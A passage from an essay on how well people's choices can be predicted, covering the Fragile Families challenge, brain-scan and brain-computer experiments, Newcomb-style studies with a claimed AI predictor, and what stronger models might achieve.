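Many teams using different methods did about equally badly, so a poor choice of method is unlikely to be the main problem. Data on more families might have helped, because 4,000 is a small number for learning how 13,000 items relate to the outcomes. In a follow-up published in 2024, Ian Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families and concluded that such outcomes should often be hard to predict, even with complex algorithms and large data sets. Some of the difficulty comes from events that happened after the last survey interview, when the children were nine, so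 the data could not include them. A predictor that could observe the families every week would have an easier task.

### Brain scans and a duel with a computer

Brain scans have so far helped predict people's choices less than one might expect. In 2008, Soon and colleagues reported that scans could predict, several seconds before people were aware of having decided, whether they would press a left or a right button. The predictions were about 60 per cent accurate, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Bode, He and colleagues repeated the experiment with a more powerful scanner in *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI* (2011) and found similar accuracy. Soon and colleagues also found similar accuracy in 2013, when they predicted whether people would choose to add or subtract two numbers.

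Lages, Boyle and Jaworska argue in *Flipping a coin in your head without monitoring outcomes?* (2013) that the scans may have picked up traces of the previous choice, because people asked to choose freely tend to alternate. When Lages and Jaworska repeated two such tasks without a scanner, a program given only the previous choice predicted the next one 61.6 and 64.1 per cent of the time. Programs that predict people's "random" sequences do about as well. The scans may still have contained more information, but a fair test would have to compare their predictions with those based on the previous choice, instead of with chance.

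*The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* describes a later experiment as a duel between ten people and a computer that read their brain signals through scalp electrodes. A player won a point by pressing a floor button while a light was green, and lost one by pressing it after the light had turned red. At first the light turned red at random times, and players won a point in about two thirds of the rounds. When the computer tried to turn it red just before each press, this fell to about one third.

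The red light revealed the prediction, so players who saw it early enough could make the prediction false by keeping still. If the light came less than about 0.2 seconds before the movement began, they could not stop themselves from starting to move. In 40 per cent of the rounds in the later stages, the computer recorded its prediction without changing the light, and many of these silent predictions came more than 0.2 seconds before the player moved. When the light did turn red, players almost never moved more than 0.2 seconds later, which suggests that they had been about to press and cancelled. Some of the red lights not followed by a movement were probably false alarms, but other brain signals showed that the player had begun to prepare a movement in at least some of these rounds.

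### When people know that someone is predicting them

Experiments based on Newcomb's problem show how people behave when they believe in a predictor. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) put one dollar in the first box and either three dollars or nothing in the second. They told some participants that an AI had filled the second box only if it expected them to take that box alone.

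In the larger of two such studies, with 601 people, 42 to 45 per cent left the dollar behind when they thought an AI had predicted them, compared with 15 per cent when they thought the contents were random. The AI made no real predictions, and people had no evidence that it was accurate, but on average they thought it was right about 62 per cent of the time.

In another study, 201 people played five rounds and saw after each one what the AI had "predicted". For half of them it always predicted one box, and for the other half it always predicted both. Its accuracy across the two groups rose from 50.7 to 59.2 per cent, although its predictions never changed. The increase came from the group it always predicted would take both boxes. Their second box was always empty, so leaving the first one earned them nothing, and more and more of them took both.

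Anyone in that group who noticed the pattern could have proved the AI wrong in every round, at a cost of a dollar each time. In the last round, 31 per cent still took only the second box. Naito and Shirado see this as lasting faith in the AI, but some of these people may have enjoyed defying it, and their choices alone don't show which. So at most about a third of the group could have met Scriven's condition that surprising the predictor be worth more than the difference between the options, even though that difference was only a dollar.

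In an earlier experiment by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky in 1992, 65 per cent of people took one box. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) objects that it wasn't a true Newcomb problem, partly because the stakes were only about a dollar and people may have cared about something other than money. In a study of contrarians, it would be important to know whether they did.

None of these experiments measures how much a real predictor's accuracy falls when people learn about it. To measure that, researchers would have to run the same predictor on two groups, tell only one group about it, and pay that group for proving it wrong. The closest evidence comes from the games against pattern-seeking programs, which made Wong and colleagues' students more random but left Bocharov and colleagues' players about as predictable.

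### What the record suggests about a stronger predictor

More capable models predict people better, but the gains have been uneven. A version of Centaur with 8 billion parameters did nearly as well as the 70-billion-parameter version on familiar experiments but generalized less reliably to new ones. In Vivalt's comparison, the largest improvement was from GPT-5.1 to the next models. Once sampling noise is subtracted, Claude Opus 4.6 has an error of 0.0149 and GPT-6 Astra 0.0145, a difference too small to mean much with so few papers. Forecasts tended to be more accurate when study descriptions were longer.

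This looks more like a shortage of information than of computing power. A digital twin is built from someone's answers to 500 questions, but it has no data on how they slept or whom they have just argued with. The Fragile Families teams had no data on the six years before the outcomes. Training Centaur needed little computing power, taking about five days on a single graphics processor.

But a superintelligent predictor might have years of a person's messages, movements and purchases as well as questionnaires, and could choose what to observe next. It might also find patterns in old data that present models miss, as the neural networks did with phone locations. Present scores are therefore closer to the minimum such a predictor could achieve than to the maximum.

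Nobody can tell from these experiments how much of the remaining error is chance. To measure it directly, researchers would have to put the same person back into exactly the same state and see whether that person chose differently. Asking again after two weeks doesn't do this, because the person has changed by then. Aaronson writes in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* that how well any device that obeys the laws of physics could predict a human brain is an unsolved scientific question, and he compares it in difficulty to P versus NP.
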